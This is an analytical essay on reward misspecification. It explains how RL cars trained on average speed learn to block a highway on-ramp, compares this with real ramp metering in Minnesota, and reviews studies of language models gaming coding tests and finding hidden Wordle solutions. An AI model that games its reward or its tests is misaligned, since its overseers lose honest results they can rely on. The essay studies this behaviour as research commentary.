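Neither paper gives a formula for commute time, but both papers' descriptions fit a measure that includes the time elapsed so far on unfinished trips. Laidlaw and colleagues write that the true reward "decreases endlessly" as the ramp cars wait, and that commute times on the ramp become arbitrarily long. Pan and colleagues attribute the longer average commute to the passengers in the controlled car, who remain stuck and so have not finished their trips. Both explanations would be wrong if trips counted only once they ended.

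The size of the drop supports the same conclusion. If the score were the total time spent on the simulated roads, it would take about 25 times as many cars on those roads to make the score 25 times worse, and one blocked ramp could hardly hold that many. A few clocks that run for the whole episode could easily produce such a drop, as could a long queue outside, if the score includes it.

The papers don't specify whether the true reward counts cars waiting outside the network. If it doesn't, it understates the harm, because a tenth car waiting outside adds nothing to the penalty, while a fourth car on the ramp adds more every second. The time accumulated by the cars on the ramp would probably still make blocking score badly. Starting each car's clock at its planned entry time, as Veksler and colleagues do, would include the time spent waiting outside.

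### What the result depends on

Blocking the ramp raises the average speed only if merging slows the highway enough. If closing the ramp on the invented road raised the highway speed only to 22 m/s instead of 25, about 23 cars would be on the highway and four on the ramp, and the average would be 18.7 m/s, which is worse than merging. An agent trained on average speed would then have to keep the ramp open, or at least not let it fill. The same reward can therefore be harmless on a quiet road and lead to blocking on a busy one.

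The length of the simulation also matters, because blocking saves time at first and loses it later. Pan and colleagues used 270-step episodes in the runs that compared policies for their detection test, but they don't say how many seconds a step covers. With one-second steps on the invented road, the run would end when the highway cars had saved 1,350 car-seconds and the queued cars had lost 1,215. A score that added up everyone's time would still slightly favour blocking, although the ten-minute totals are clearly against it. Pan and colleagues' policies did increase average commute time within an episode, so either delays built up faster on their road than in the example or their measure counted them sooner, as running clocks would.

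Discounting has much the same effect as a shorter episode. Laidlaw and colleagues discount each step by 0.99. On the invented road, with one step per second, this gives a discounted saving of about 500 car-seconds on the highway and a discounted loss of about 330 in the queue, even if the ramp stays closed forever and every waiting car counts. A designer could choose the right quantity as the true reward and still approve a permanent block, because most of the waiting is too far in the future to count for much. The 25-fold drop that Laidlaw and colleagues measured shows that their own score did not have this problem. It could easily arise in another simulator with short time steps, though, because a discount of 0.99 per step would give little weight to anything after the first few seconds of traffic.

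Neither average speed nor total delay shows how the delay is distributed among the cars. Before the 300-second mark on the invented road, blocking the ramp saves time in total, but it takes a few seconds off many trips and adds minutes to a few. At 300 seconds, the 150 highway cars that have entered since the ramp closed have saved 10 seconds each. The ten ramp cars have lost 150 seconds each on average, and the one at the front has lost nearly 300.

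Holding cars back for a short time can be reasonable. In the first two and a half minutes of the example, each second that the ramp stays closed saves more time on the highway than it adds in the queue. The example leaves out the delay when the ramp reopens and the waiting cars merge, which could cancel some or all of the saving. Traffic engineers deliberately delay cars on the ramp to keep the highway moving, using ramp meters, which are traffic lights that let cars onto a highway a few at a time.

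## Ramp meters: when holding cars back shortens journeys

Blocking the on-ramp resembles ramp metering, which also makes some drivers wait so that others can move faster. When Minnesota switched off its ramp meters, its highways became slower and more dangerous. But ramp meters shorten journeys overall only under certain conditions, which a car that parks on the ramp permanently will usually not meet.

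### The capacity drop

*Ramp Metering*, a primer from the US Federal Highway Administration, describes the usual layout, in which cars queue behind a stop line and a light releases them one at a time, often at a rate that depends on how busy the highway is. Without a meter, cars tend to arrive in tight groups, and highway drivers have to slow down or even stop to let them in. Single cars fit into gaps in the traffic more easily.

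Meters also help prevent the capacity drop, in which fewer cars an hour get through a merge once a queue forms just upstream of it. The loss can last for the rest of the rush hour. Cassidy and Rudjanakanoknad (2005), in *On-Ramp Metering Experiments to Increase Freeway Merge Capacity*, filmed a merge in San Diego where the flow fell one morning from 9,600 to 8,700 cars an hour. The slowdown began in the lane next to the ramp. When 16 cars had collected in a short stretch of that lane, drivers behind them began changing lanes to get around them, which spread the queue across the whole highway.

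Five minutes after the drop, the researchers began cutting the ramp's release rate from 740 cars an hour to 400 for short periods. The highway queue cleared after 12 minutes. Four minutes later they put the rate back to 740, and the flow returned to 9,600. The recovery lasted only four minutes that morning and never more than 13 in this first set of experiments. Holding cars on the ramp helped because it was temporary, since the full flow came back only after the meter let more ramp cars through again.

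A simple count shows why the flow out of the merge matters so much. Let A(t) be the number of cars that have tried to enter the road by time t, and D(t) the number that have left it. The difference is the number of cars that are driving, queuing on the ramp or waiting to get in. Adding it up over a period of length T gives everyone's time together:

$$\text{total time}=\int_0^T \left[A(t)-D(t)\right]dt$$

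A meter doesn't change A unless drivers take another route, so it can lower the total only by getting cars off the road sooner. Avoiding the San Diego capacity drop does this, because 900 more cars get through each hour the higher flow lasts. The invented road in the worked example has no capacity drop, so blocking its ramp gets a few highway cars out early but then holds back one ramp car every 30 seconds.

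### Switching off the meters in Minnesota

By 2000, the Minnesota Department of Transportation had about 430 ramp meters around Minneapolis and St Paul. According to streets.mn's *Ramp Meter at I-35W* (2014), the department had seen that highways carried more cars, at higher speeds, when the meters were on, and inferred that the meters reduced total delay. Highway speed leaves out the time drivers spend in ramp queues, as the agent's reward largely does, though a count of cars carried would at least reflect a closed ramp.

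Some members of the public doubted that the meters worked, and the state legislature ordered a test. Cambridge Systematics' *Twin Cities Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2001), by the consultancy that led the study, gives the results. The team collected data for five weeks with the meters running normally. On 16 October, MnDOT set every meter in the region to flashing yellow, which let drivers enter freely, and kept them that way until 8 December. The team skipped the first week of the shutdown so that drivers could adjust, then collected data for another five weeks. They concentrated on four highway corridors, where they timed journeys, counted cars and measured ramp delays:

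| Peak-period average | Meters on | Meters off |
|---|---|---|
| Highway speed | 53.5 mph | 46.1 mph |
| Time to drive the test stretch (about 9 miles) | 10.8 min | 13.2 min |
| Standard deviation of that time | 2.1 min | 4.0 min |
| Cars on the highway, per corridor | 14,442 | 13,168 |
| Time on the ramp, per car | 2.6 min | 0.3 min |

MnDOT's *Twin Cities Metro Area Ramp Meter Study* reports that speed fell by 7%, but it fell by 7 mph, or 14%. At the busiest times, the total distance driven by highway traffic also fell by 14%.

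Crashes on the metered highways in peak periods rose from 261 to 476. Part of the rise was seasonal, because the days were getting shorter and the weather worse. Using the same weeks in 1998 and 1999, the team estimated that 377 crashes would have happened anyway, so the shutdown raised the number by about 26%. The estimate relies on only two earlier autumns, and unusually bad weather in 2000 could account for some of the increase. But side-swipes, the kind of crash one would expect from worse merging, tripled.

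Metering saved much less travel time than the change in speed suggests. In Cambridge Systematics' example of an average corridor, it saved highway drivers 590 hours in each peak period but delayed ramp drivers by 516. For the whole region, they estimated a net saving of 25,121 hours a year, or about 100 hours per working day. That was worth $247,000 out of a total annual benefit of $40 million. More predictable journeys were worth $25.4 million and fewer crashes $18.2 million, while extra fuel use cost $8 million. The travel-time figure is probably too low, because many commuters drove much further than the nine-mile test stretches. Even so, most of the estimated benefit came from predictability and safety, which neither reward in the simulated merge measures.

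The results also varied a great deal between roads. Repeating the consultants' sum with their figures for each road gives:

| Road and peak period | Hours saved on the highway | Hours lost on the ramps |
|---|---|---|
| I-494 southbound, morning | 900 | 360 |
| I-35E southbound, morning | 880 | 270 |
| I-94 westbound, morning | 790 | 450 |
| I-94 eastbound, afternoon | 800 | 500 |
| I-35E northbound, afternoon | 110 | 160 |
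| I-494 northbound, afternoon | 260 | 420 |
| I-35W northbound, morning | 140 | 390 |
| I-94 westbound, afternoon | 890 | 1,210 |

In the last four rows, drivers lost more time on the ramps than they gained on the highway. Drivers on I-35W seem to have noticed, since those surveyed tended to think their trips got shorter when the meters went off. Highway speeds rose with metering in all eight cases, so an engineer who looked only at speed would have counted every one as a success.

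### Who does the waiting

Drivers complained mostly about the ramps, where they typically reported waiting five or six minutes. That was about twice the measured average for the peak period, but close to what the consultants measured in the busiest hour. With the meters off, about 70% of those surveyed on the test corridors wanted MnDOT to change how it ran them, about 20% wanted them off permanently, and only about 10% wanted them run as before. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Mn/DOT Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2002) reports that support for a complete shutdown fell from 21% in 2000 to about 14% in 2001.

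The waiting was unevenly shared. Only 54% of peak-period travellers on the test corridors regularly went through a working meter. Most of the others started their trips outside the metered area, found the meter flashing yellow, or used a bypass lane for cars with passengers, so they got a faster highway without the wait. Zhang and Levinson (2001), in *Travel Time Variability After A Shock*, found that the meters helped long trips more than short ones. A driver going two junctions waits as long at the ramp as one crossing the city, but has far less highway on which to make up the time.

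One message in the Minnesota Legislative Reference Library's *Correspondence of Ted Volk* defends this arrangement on the grounds that metering aims at the total welfare of drivers. It argues that letting people from the suburb of Edina onto the highway unchecked whenever their junction fills up would lengthen the trips of people in neighbouring Richfield. The argument has some force, but it depends on the total improving, and in half the cases in the table it did not.

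### Limits on the queue

After the study, MnDOT shortened the meters' operating hours, made them turn green sooner, and in 2002 began introducing a system that adjusts each meter to its queue. MnDOT's *Ramp meters* lists maximum waits of four minutes on local ramps and two minutes on ramps between highways. Detectors track the queue, and the timing changes every 30 seconds. If the ramp gets too full, the meter releases cars faster, even when the highway is stop-and-go. MnDOT leaves some ramps unmetered because they carry too little traffic to matter, or so much that the wait would exceed the limit.

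These limits can slow traffic on the highway. According to U.S. Department of Transportation figures, highway speeds were 5% to 10% lower in 2001, after MnDOT had relaxed the meters, than in 2000, although other changes in traffic could explain part of that. *Evaluation and Improvement of the Stratified Ramp Metering Algorithm Through Microscopic Simulation* (Michalopoulos, Xin and Hourdos, 2005) found that the newer strategy greatly reduced ramp delays compared with the old one, which MnDOT had designed to favour highway flow. But according to *Improving Minnesota's Stratified Ramp Control Strategy*, the maximum wait made the highway perform worse. In San Diego, long ramp queues forced Cassidy and Rudjanakanoknad to release cars faster again before the highway queue had cleared.

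### What a learned ramp meter rewards

Reinforcement learning can also control the meter itself. Mehamlia, Farhi and Bouali (2026), in *Ramp Metering Control via Hybrid State Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network in SUMO to choose how long the light stays green. Its reward is

$$r=1.5\,v_m+v_u+0.5\,v_d-2\,o_m-o_u-q-20\,C$$

Here v_m, v_u and v_d are the average speeds at the merge, upstream and downstream, as fractions of the free-flow speed. The o terms measure how densely cars occupy the road at the merge and upstream. q is the ramp queue as a fraction of the space on the ramp, and C rises from 0 when the ramp is 90% full to 1 when it is full.

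Without the last two terms, the reward would be much like average speed, and a closed ramp could score close to the maximum of 3. With them, a full ramp scores at best 3 − 1 − 20 = −18. A highway at a standstill with an empty ramp scores about −3, so the agent does better by letting the highway jam than by filling the ramp. It also can't close the ramp, because the shortest green it can choose is five seconds. But a queue filling 85% of the ramp lowers the reward by only 0.85, and the reward doesn't depend on how long any one driver has waited.

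Mehamlia and colleagues measured total travel time over 50 simulated hours with different traffic. It averaged 160 vehicle-hours with no meter, 117 with ALINEA, a standard rule that adjusts the release rate to keep the highway near a target density, and 104 with their controller, which had data from only some of the cars. With no meter, the ramp queue hardly ever overflowed, but total travel time was the highest. They trained their controller only once and tested it on one junction, so its gain over ALINEA may not carry over to other roads.

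Total travel time can mislead if it leaves some cars out. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Freeway Traffic Control Concerning Emissions*, Goncu, Silgu and Celikoglu (2026) compared ALINEA with controllers they trained with PPO to set both ramp meters and speed limits. When all the cars followed the human-driver model, ALINEA had the lowest total travel time, which they attribute to "aggressive queue-holding", but it also let far fewer cars through than the learned controllers. Letting fewer cars through would normally raise a total that included every waiting car, so their total probably omits some of the cars that ALINEA held back.

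### When the agent's stop would count as good control

A ramp meter keeps releasing cars, and the engineers who evaluate it count the time spent on the ramp, whereas the blocking policy never releases its car and its reward doesn't include waiting time. A particular stop shortens journeys if everyone's total travel time, including that of cars still waiting to enter, is lower than it would have been without the stop, measured over a period long enough for the queue to clear. This is true even if the agent was rewarded only for average speed. The total should also cover enough of the road network, since a Caltrans summary of a model with two bottlenecks reports that successfully controlling some bottlenecks can make the whole network worse.

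Stopping a car on the ramp can save time overall only if merging reduces the road's flow. This can happen in a simulator. In Cui and colleagues' merge, the best controller got about 16% more cars through than human-model drivers did. On a road like that, a car that waited on the ramp for a minute or two and then merged might shorten the total travel time.

A single controlled car makes a poor meter, though. When it moves off, the human-model cars behind it follow in a tight group, which meters are supposed to prevent. The policy could space cars out better if it drove every second or third car on the ramp. It would also need more information, because real meters respond to detectors on the highway and along the ramp, while the 2022 policy has no information beyond the controlled car's immediate neighbours.

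Closing the ramp permanently can reduce total travel time, even counting the cars stuck on the ramp. In Cui and colleagues' merge, the backlog grows by 642 cars an hour under human-model driving. If closing the ramp let all the highway traffic through, the backlog would grow by only the 200 cars an hour that wanted to use the ramp. Total travel time would then be lower, although no car on the ramp would ever arrive. A maximum wait like MnDOT's would prevent this but make total travel time somewhat higher. The limit matters more in the simulator than in Minnesota, where a driver facing a long queue can take another road.

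## How blocking appears as the agent grows more capable

In the 2022 study, small networks trained on average speed merged, while large ones stopped on the ramp and blocked it. Pan and colleagues offered this as evidence that a flawed reward does more damage as the agent trained on it becomes more capable. They varied four things that might make an agent more capable. In traffic, these were the size of the network and the precision of its actions. In Riverraid, they varied training time, and the true reward rose at first and then fell. In the pandemic model, they varied observation quality, and testing more of the population raised the proxy reward but somewhat lowered the true reward.

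### Changing the size of the network

Pan and colleagues changed the number of layers and the number of units in each layer, which altered the parameter count by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand, depending on the simulator. To see what such factors mean for the merge, take a policy with the six inputs described earlier and two outputs, the mean and the spread of the distribution from which the agent draws its acceleration. With L hidden layers of w units each, the number of parameters is

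$$P=7w+(L-1)\,w(w+1)+2(w+1)$$

because every unit has one weight for each unit in the layer before it, plus a constant. Some example sizes:

| Hidden layers | Units per layer | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 38 |
| 2 | 16 | 418 |
| 2 | 64 | 4,738 |
| 2 | 256 | 68,098 |
| 4 | 512 | 792,578 |

The last row lists the dimensions that Laidlaw and colleagues used for the same task. As width grows, the middle term of the formula soon dominates, so a network ten times as wide has roughly a hundred times as many parameters.

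When average speed was the proxy reward in the merge simulator, larger networks earned more proxy reward but less true reward, with a sudden drop in true reward at one point. Pan and colleagues plot these results without printing the values, so the exact size of the drop is not available. They tried nine flawed rewards across four simulators. In five, larger networks did worse on the true reward, and four of those five showed a sharp change in behaviour. In the other four, larger networks did not do worse at the sizes they tried.

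The rise in the proxy reward matters because a car can also stop on a ramp for lack of skill. *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (2019) reports that an agent with a small network (layers of 64 and 32 units), when trained directly in dense traffic, learned to stand still in the merge lane and never made use of other drivers' willingness to let it in. Starting the training with only 5 to 12 cars and adding more later fixed this. *Act to Reason* (2021) describes a similar failure, in which a car that had sensibly waited for traffic stayed on the ramp after the traffic moved on. Because its reward penalized this, the average reward dropped suddenly around the 200th and 900th episodes of one training run, then recovered as random exploration got the car moving again.

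In both of those simulators, the stationary car earned a low training reward, and better training made it merge. In the 2022 study, the cars controlled by the larger networks stopped and scored higher on average speed, so better training would tend to keep them stopped. Researchers can tell whether a stopped car is exploiting the reward or has failed to learn by checking whether the training reward went up.

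### Parameter count as a measure of capability

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a larger network doesn't always make a more capable agent, which is why they tried the other measures. *Parameter Scaling Comes for RL, Maybe*, an essay about two DeepMind papers from January 2023, explains that reinforcement-learning models, unlike language models, had not reliably improved with size. In the DeepMind papers, larger networks did perform better, but only with the right techniques. On the merge, proxy reward rose with network size, so the larger networks were better at the task they trained on. Plotting true reward against proxy reward, without the parameter count, would be more direct, since a large but badly trained network has no particular tendency to exploit anything.

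It is also odd that blocking should require a large network. The 38-parameter network in the table can represent a policy that always brakes hard, with every weight at zero and one constant strongly negative. A policy that always accelerates is just as simple and would probably merge most of the time, since the simulator's right-of-way rules and the human-model drivers handle the rest of the merge. If the same network also drives cars on the highway, it has to treat the two roads differently, but a few units are enough for that because position is one of its inputs.

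The small networks could therefore probably represent blocking but failed to find it. Small updates are often less likely to leave larger networks stuck with a mediocre policy. If that happened here, the threshold depends on the training as well as on the road and the reward, and longer training or more exploration could move it. One could test this by starting a small network from the blocking behaviour and continuing to train it on average speed. If it kept blocking, then size mattered for discovering the exploit but made little difference to carrying it out.

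This would make the threshold unreliable as a safety margin. Even if a designer found that networks below 5,000 parameters always merged, a different learning rate or a lucky training run might lead one to block.

### Rounding the car's acceleration

In the second traffic experiment, Pan and colleagues kept the network at one size and changed how finely it could control the car. They rounded each acceleration a that the policy produced to the nearest multiple of a step ε:

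$$a_{\text{used}}=\varepsilon\cdot\text{round}\left(\frac{a}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

If ε is 1 m/s², for example, an output of 0.4 rounds to 0 and an output of −0.7 rounds to −1. If ε is 0.1, both outputs stay the same. As the steps became finer, the proxy reward stayed about level and the true reward fell.

The paper doesn't specify which of its traffic rewards the agent trained on, so this may not be a result about blocking. Precise control of acceleration would probably matter little for blocking. A car travelling at 10 m/s can stop in ten seconds by braking at 1 m/s², so an agent restricted to accelerations of −1, 0 and 1 m/s² can easily park on the ramp. The agent can also approximate finer control by alternating between 0 and 1 on successive steps, which averages 0.5. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, as in one of the early Flow experiments, the difference would hardly affect the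 traffic.

Rounding might make blocking harder to discover, though. With ε at 1 m/s², every output between −0.5 and 0.5 has the same effect, so a slight shift toward braking changes nothing unless randomness in the policy's actions pushes some of them past the boundary. Finer steps would make it easier for training to move gradually from merging, through a slow approach, to a stop. But then the proxy reward should have risen too, and it didn't.

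Finer control didn't raise the proxy reward, which suggests a slightly different explanation from the one for network size. Probably several ways of driving earned about the same proxy reward but differed in true reward, and finer control moved the agent toward the worse ones. The flawed reward is still part of the problem, since it gave the agent no reason to prefer the better ones. But because the proxy reward didn't rise, the result is weaker evidence that more capable agents exploit it more successfully.

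The experiment also doesn't quite match its motivation. Pan and colleagues give the example of a car that can correct its course every millisecond instead of every second, but their test varies how finely the agent can adjust each action, not how often it acts. More frequent decisions would shorten the agent's reaction time, but finer adjustments would not.

### How sudden the change was

Pan and colleagues define a phase transition as a capability threshold at which the agent's behaviour changes qualitatively and the true reward drops sharply. The merge seems to meet both conditions. They argue that such thresholds make AI systems hard to monitor, because tests on less capable agents don't show what a more capable one will do.

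The strength of the evidence for a sharp threshold depends partly on the number of training runs at each size, which Pan and colleagues don't report. Two runs of the same size can end differently because training starts from random weights and involves random actions. In slides for an MIT course, Wu (2024) says five or fewer runs are typical in deep reinforcement learning because training is expensive.

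A gradual change can look sudden when there are only a few runs. Suppose that each run ends in either merging or blocking, and that the chance of blocking rises evenly over six network sizes, from 0% at the smallest through 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% to 100% at the largest. With only one run per size, there is a 61% chance that every merging run is at a smaller size than every blocking run. The plot would then show a single jump from merging to blocking, even though each of the middle four sizes could have produced either outcome.

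With five runs per size, the picture depends on how the researcher combines them. The table uses the scores from Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment, −2.3 thousand for human-like driving as a stand-in for merging and −57.4 thousand for blocking:

| Runs that block, out of five | Mean true reward (thousands) | Median true reward (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.3 | −2.3 |
| 1 | −13.3 | −2.3 |
| 2 | −24.3 | −2.3 |
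| 3 | −35.4 | −57.4 |
| 4 | −46.4 | −57.4 |
| 5 | −57.4 | −57.4 |

The mean falls steadily as more runs block, while the median does not change until a third run blocks, then drops all at once. The mean is also misleading, because it gives scores such as −24.3 that no single policy earned. The most informative plot would show each run as its own point. If blocking is all or nothing, the points would form two bands, and the number of points in each band would change with size.

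All five of Laidlaw and colleagues' runs, which used the largest network in the earlier table, seem to have led to blocking. If the chance of blocking at that size were only 50%, all five runs would block about 3% of the time. However, Laidlaw and colleagues tuned their settings to produce reward hacking and trained only one size on this task, so their runs support the upper end of Pan and colleagues' curve but don't help locate the threshold.

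### Whether the measure creates the jump

Researchers have had a similar dispute about language models. Some abilities seemed to appear abruptly once the models passed a certain size, but Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring. If a model must get ten steps right to earn any credit, and gets each one right 80% of the time, it earns credit on about 11% of problems (0.8¹⁰). At 90% per step it earns credit on 35%, and at 98% on 82%. The score seems to jump late even though the skill improves smoothly. A common reply is that people often need the whole answer to be right, so the jump matters to them whatever its cause.

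The true reward in the merge isn't all-or-nothing, since a car that waits 30 seconds lowers it less than one that waits for the whole episode. So the objection doesn't apply in its simple form. But the queue's total waiting time grows faster than the length of the blockage, because more cars join the queue in the meantime. On the invented road in the worked example, blocking the ramp ten times as long causes a hundred times as much waiting. If larger networks blocked the ramp for gradually longer periods, the true reward could still look almost flat across the small networks and then drop sharply.

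The axis can add to this effect. Parameter counts that span several orders of magnitude are usually plotted on a log scale, so a change between 4,000 and 40,000 parameters occupies a short stretch and looks like a step. Researchers could settle most of these doubts by measuring the behaviour directly. They could plot how long the controlled car stands still, or the share of ramp cars that merge, which Ibork and colleagues report in their recent merging study. A smooth rise in waiting time would mean that the jump comes from the score, while a move straight from a few seconds to the whole episode would support the original claim.

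### Policies between merging and blocking

Pan and colleagues describe the behaviour on each side of the transition but nothing in between, which fits the idea of two distinct strategies. Intermediate policies are possible, though, since a car can approach slowly, or wait a while and then go.

On the invented road, blocking the ramp until it fills and then letting the cars merge would earn more reward than keeping a full ramp blocked. Suppose the controlled car holds the ramp for the two minutes it takes to fill. The average speed during the hold is 22.3 m/s. If the average then drops to 20 m/s for 30 seconds while the cars merge, the whole cycle averages 21.8 m/s, compared with 20.8 m/s for a ramp that stays full. The cycle remains better as long as the average during the merge stays above 15 m/s. It would also be much better for the people on the ramp, who would each wait at most two minutes.

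So an agent that was even better at raising average speed might reopen the ramp now and then, if the road resembled this invented one. Its policy would have to time each reopening. The position and speed of the car behind are among the policy's six inputs, so it can detect when the first car has joined the queue, but not how many have joined since. Each new queue would also need a controlled car at its front. Given these limits, a permanent block may well be the best the policies could do. The invented road is also too crude to show whether reopening the ramp would raise average speed on Pan and colleagues' road, where the cars leaving the ramp together might slow the highway for much longer than 30 seconds.

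How average speed changes between merging and blocking may also explain why so few policies end up in between. A car that approaches the junction slowly holds up the cars behind it, and if it still merges, the highway traffic may have to brake even harder for it. In that case, average speed would fall before it rose, and a policy trained in small steps would either return to merging or, with enough random variation, reach blocking. If slowing down instead raises the reward from the start, as the priority rule at the junction might allow, intermediate policies would be easier to find during training. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by observing how the car drives at regular points in training.

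### What studies of language models find

The 2022 experiments used small networks that started with no knowledge of driving or of what their designers wanted. They led to the conclusion that agents get better at discovering subtle flaws in their rewards as they become more capable. Researchers have since taken up the question with language models, and several recent measurements suggest the opposite. Surveys still often repeat the earlier conclusion as a general rule, and *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) states it too.

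*SpecBench* (2026) tests coding agents on long programming tasks. It measures reward hacking as the gap between their programs' scores on tests the agents can run as they work and their scores on held-out tests. It uses each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, as a rough measure of capability. More capable models tended to have smaller gaps, although even the strongest had one. Nearly all the models did very well on the visible tests, but weaker models scored much lower on the held-out ones.

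That gap doesn't distinguish exploiting the tests from being unable to do better. A weak model that honestly tries to build the whole program, fixes every failure it can see and misses the rest would also have a large gap. Some of the downward trend therefore probably comes from stronger models writing better software. This confusion is much less likely in the merge, because a car that stays parked for the whole episode plainly isn't trying to merge.

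*EvilGenie* (2025) also tests models on programming problems, 145 of them unambiguous and 9 ambiguous. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the rate of reward hacking fell as accuracy on the benchmark rose, for both kinds of problem. Across all the models, the rate showed no significant trend over time. The results don't rule out that hacking is as common as before and has moved to harder tasks, which seems plausible, since a model has little reason to cheat on a problem it can solve. All the models hacked far more on the ambiguous problems, but with only nine of these, each problem changes a model's rate by 11 percentage points, so comparisons between models on them are unreliable.

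Other studies show that capable models still exploit their tests. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, caught OpenAI's reasoning model o3 doing so. It also compares DeepSeek-V3 with a sibling model to test whether reinforcement learning causes the hacking or merely tends to come with greater capability. The 2022 sweep didn't have this problem because every network in it learned entirely by reinforcement learning and only the network's size changed.

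*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) comes closest to the sudden change on the merge. Models played ten games of Wordle in a row, with the solution hidden in the environment and the earlier games kept in memory. Three models had 20 runs each, or 200 games per model. Two other models, Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5, never hacked in this set-up. The models that hacked often played several games before finding the solution, and after that they almost always used it. As in the merge, there were two distinct ways of getting reward, and a model that had found the second rarely went back to the first. Memory alone could explain this, because a model that finds the solution in one game has a record of where to look in the next. The switch also happened within a single run of a fixed model, so it doesn't show whether larger models switch more often.

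### Why the two kinds of evidence differ

The studies of language models don't necessarily contradict the 2022 result, because the rewards differ. In most programming tasks, a correct program passes all the tests. Hard-coding the expected outputs, one of the exploits listed in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), also passes them all, but it can't earn more reward than an honest solution. As a model improves, the honest solution becomes easier to find, and the need for the exploit goes away.

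On the merge, blocking the ramp earns more reward than honest driving. If the highway cars always have to slow down for a merging car, no amount of merging skill would close the gap, so an agent that gets better at raising average speed is more likely to end up blocking the ramp. One would expect greater capability to increase reward hacking when the exploit scores higher than any honest solution, and to reduce it when a correct solution can earn full marks. *EvilGenie*'s ambiguous problems presumably sometimes fall into the first group, since a program that follows a reasonable reading of the task can still fail the tests. The higher rate of hacking on them fits this explanation, but nine problems are too few to establish it.

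*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* attributes part of the problem to sparse supervision, because a reward that depends only on the final result leaves the earlier steps unconstrained. But more frequent rewards aren't enough. In the merge simulator, the agent receives a reward at every step, and each one has the same flaw in how it treats the cars on the ramp.

The traffic result can't predict how often a language model will cheat, or at what size it will start. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people want from programs, and its training also rewards following instructions, while the driving network learns only from a numerical reward. The traffic networks also had just two strategies worth considering, whereas a model that can run code and edit files may have dozens. For language models too, though, much can probably depend on how much reward the best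 exploit offers. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* describes an example in which no model grows. One model repeatedly revises its output to satisfy another model that judges it, and the judge's score can keep rising while the output gets worse.

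## Three other flawed traffic rewards

Average speed was one of four flawed rewards that Pan and colleagues tried in their traffic simulations. Of the other three, one penalized acceleration too little, one penalized lane changes too little, and one counted speed only near the merge. Larger networks trained on the lane-change or near-merge reward did worse on the true reward, and the drop was sudden in both cases. The weak acceleration penalty caused no such drop.

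### Wrong weights, wrong measure, too small an area

Pan and colleagues sort flawed rewards into three kinds. In misweighting, the proxy and the true reward include the same goals but weight them differently. Their example is a reward that combines commute time with acceleration but penalizes acceleration too little, so the cars emit more carbon than the designers would accept. In an ontological error, the proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same concept, such as average speed instead of commute time. In a scope error, the proxy covers too small an area or too short a time. For example, a city that monitored speeds only on its highways might push congestion onto local streets without noticing.

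| Flaw in the reward | Kind of error | Road | Did true reward fall? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration penalty too small | Misweighting | Merge (probably) | No | No |
| Lane-change penalty too small | Misweighting | Bottleneck (probably) | Yes | Yes |
| Speed in place of commute time | Ontological | Merge | Yes | Yes |
| Speed counted only near the merge | Scope | Merge | Yes | Yes |

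*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026), which reuses the merge, shows the difference between wrong weights and a wrong measure most clearly. Its true reward puts a weight of 1 on commute time, 1 on acceleration and 0.1 on headway, the gap to the car ahead. Its proxy keeps these weights but replaces commute time with speed. Changing the weights could not repair the proxy, because it has no commute term.

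Other cases are harder to classify. Pan and colleagues class their pandemic reward that ignores political cost as ontological, but it could equally be called misweighting, since it gives political cost a weight of zero and the true reward gives it a positive weight (10 in the version Liu and colleagues use). Average speed on an open road also has a scope error, since it leaves out the cars waiting to enter. Ending an episode before the queue on the ramp has done most of its damage would be a scope error in time.

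### Speed measured only near the merge

Pan and colleagues ran the near-merge reward on the same highway and on-ramp as the speed reward. They report that true reward fell suddenly as the networks grew, but they don't describe what the agent did or how much of the road the measurement covered.

Blocking the ramp would probably pay even better under this reward than under average speed for the whole road. On the invented road from the worked example, a highway car enters every two seconds. Traffic runs at 20 m/s if the ramp cars merge and 25 m/s if the controlled car blocks the ramp. Suppose that the reward counts only the cars on the 200 m of highway around the junction and on the last few metres of the ramp:

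| What the controlled car does | Cars counted | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Merges | 5 at 20 m/s | 20 |
| Stops inside the measured area | 4 at 25 m/s, 1 stopped | 20 |
| Stops on the ramp before the measured area | 4 at 25 m/s | 25 |

A car that stops inside the area gains nothing, because too few other cars are there to offset its speed of zero. A car that stops a little before the area raises the reward by a quarter. Neither that car nor the queue behind it counts toward the reward, however long the queue gets. The car's position is one of the policy's inputs, so the policy could learn where to stop.

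The narrower measure would favour blocking on quieter roads too. If closing the ramp raised highway speed only to 22 m/s, blocking would lower the average over the whole invented road, but the average near the junction would still rise from 20 to 22 m/s. This example shows what the reward would favour on a road like this one, not what Pan and colleagues' agents learned. A different strategy might have earned more reward, such as using a controlled car on the highway to hold traffic back before the measured area.

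A reward based on speed near the merge differs from the true reward in two ways. It uses speed instead of commute time, and it covers only a small area. This experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the drop came from the scope error, the use of a small area. A cleaner test would reward short commute times for only some of the cars, or use average speed over the whole road as the true reward.

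### The bottleneck and its lane changes

The second road, which Pan and colleagues label Traffic-Bot, is a highway that narrows from four lanes to two and then to one. Between 1 and 4 controlled cars drive through it with 10 to 20 human-model cars, so the policy controls about 5% to 29% of the traffic. As on the merge, it sets only the controlled cars' accelerations.

The layout comes from Flow, where it is a scaled-down model of the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge just past the toll booths. The real bridge narrows there from 15 lanes to 8 and then to 5. According to Villarreal and colleagues, the original version has only passenger cars, and its simulated capacity drops once too many cars try to enter.

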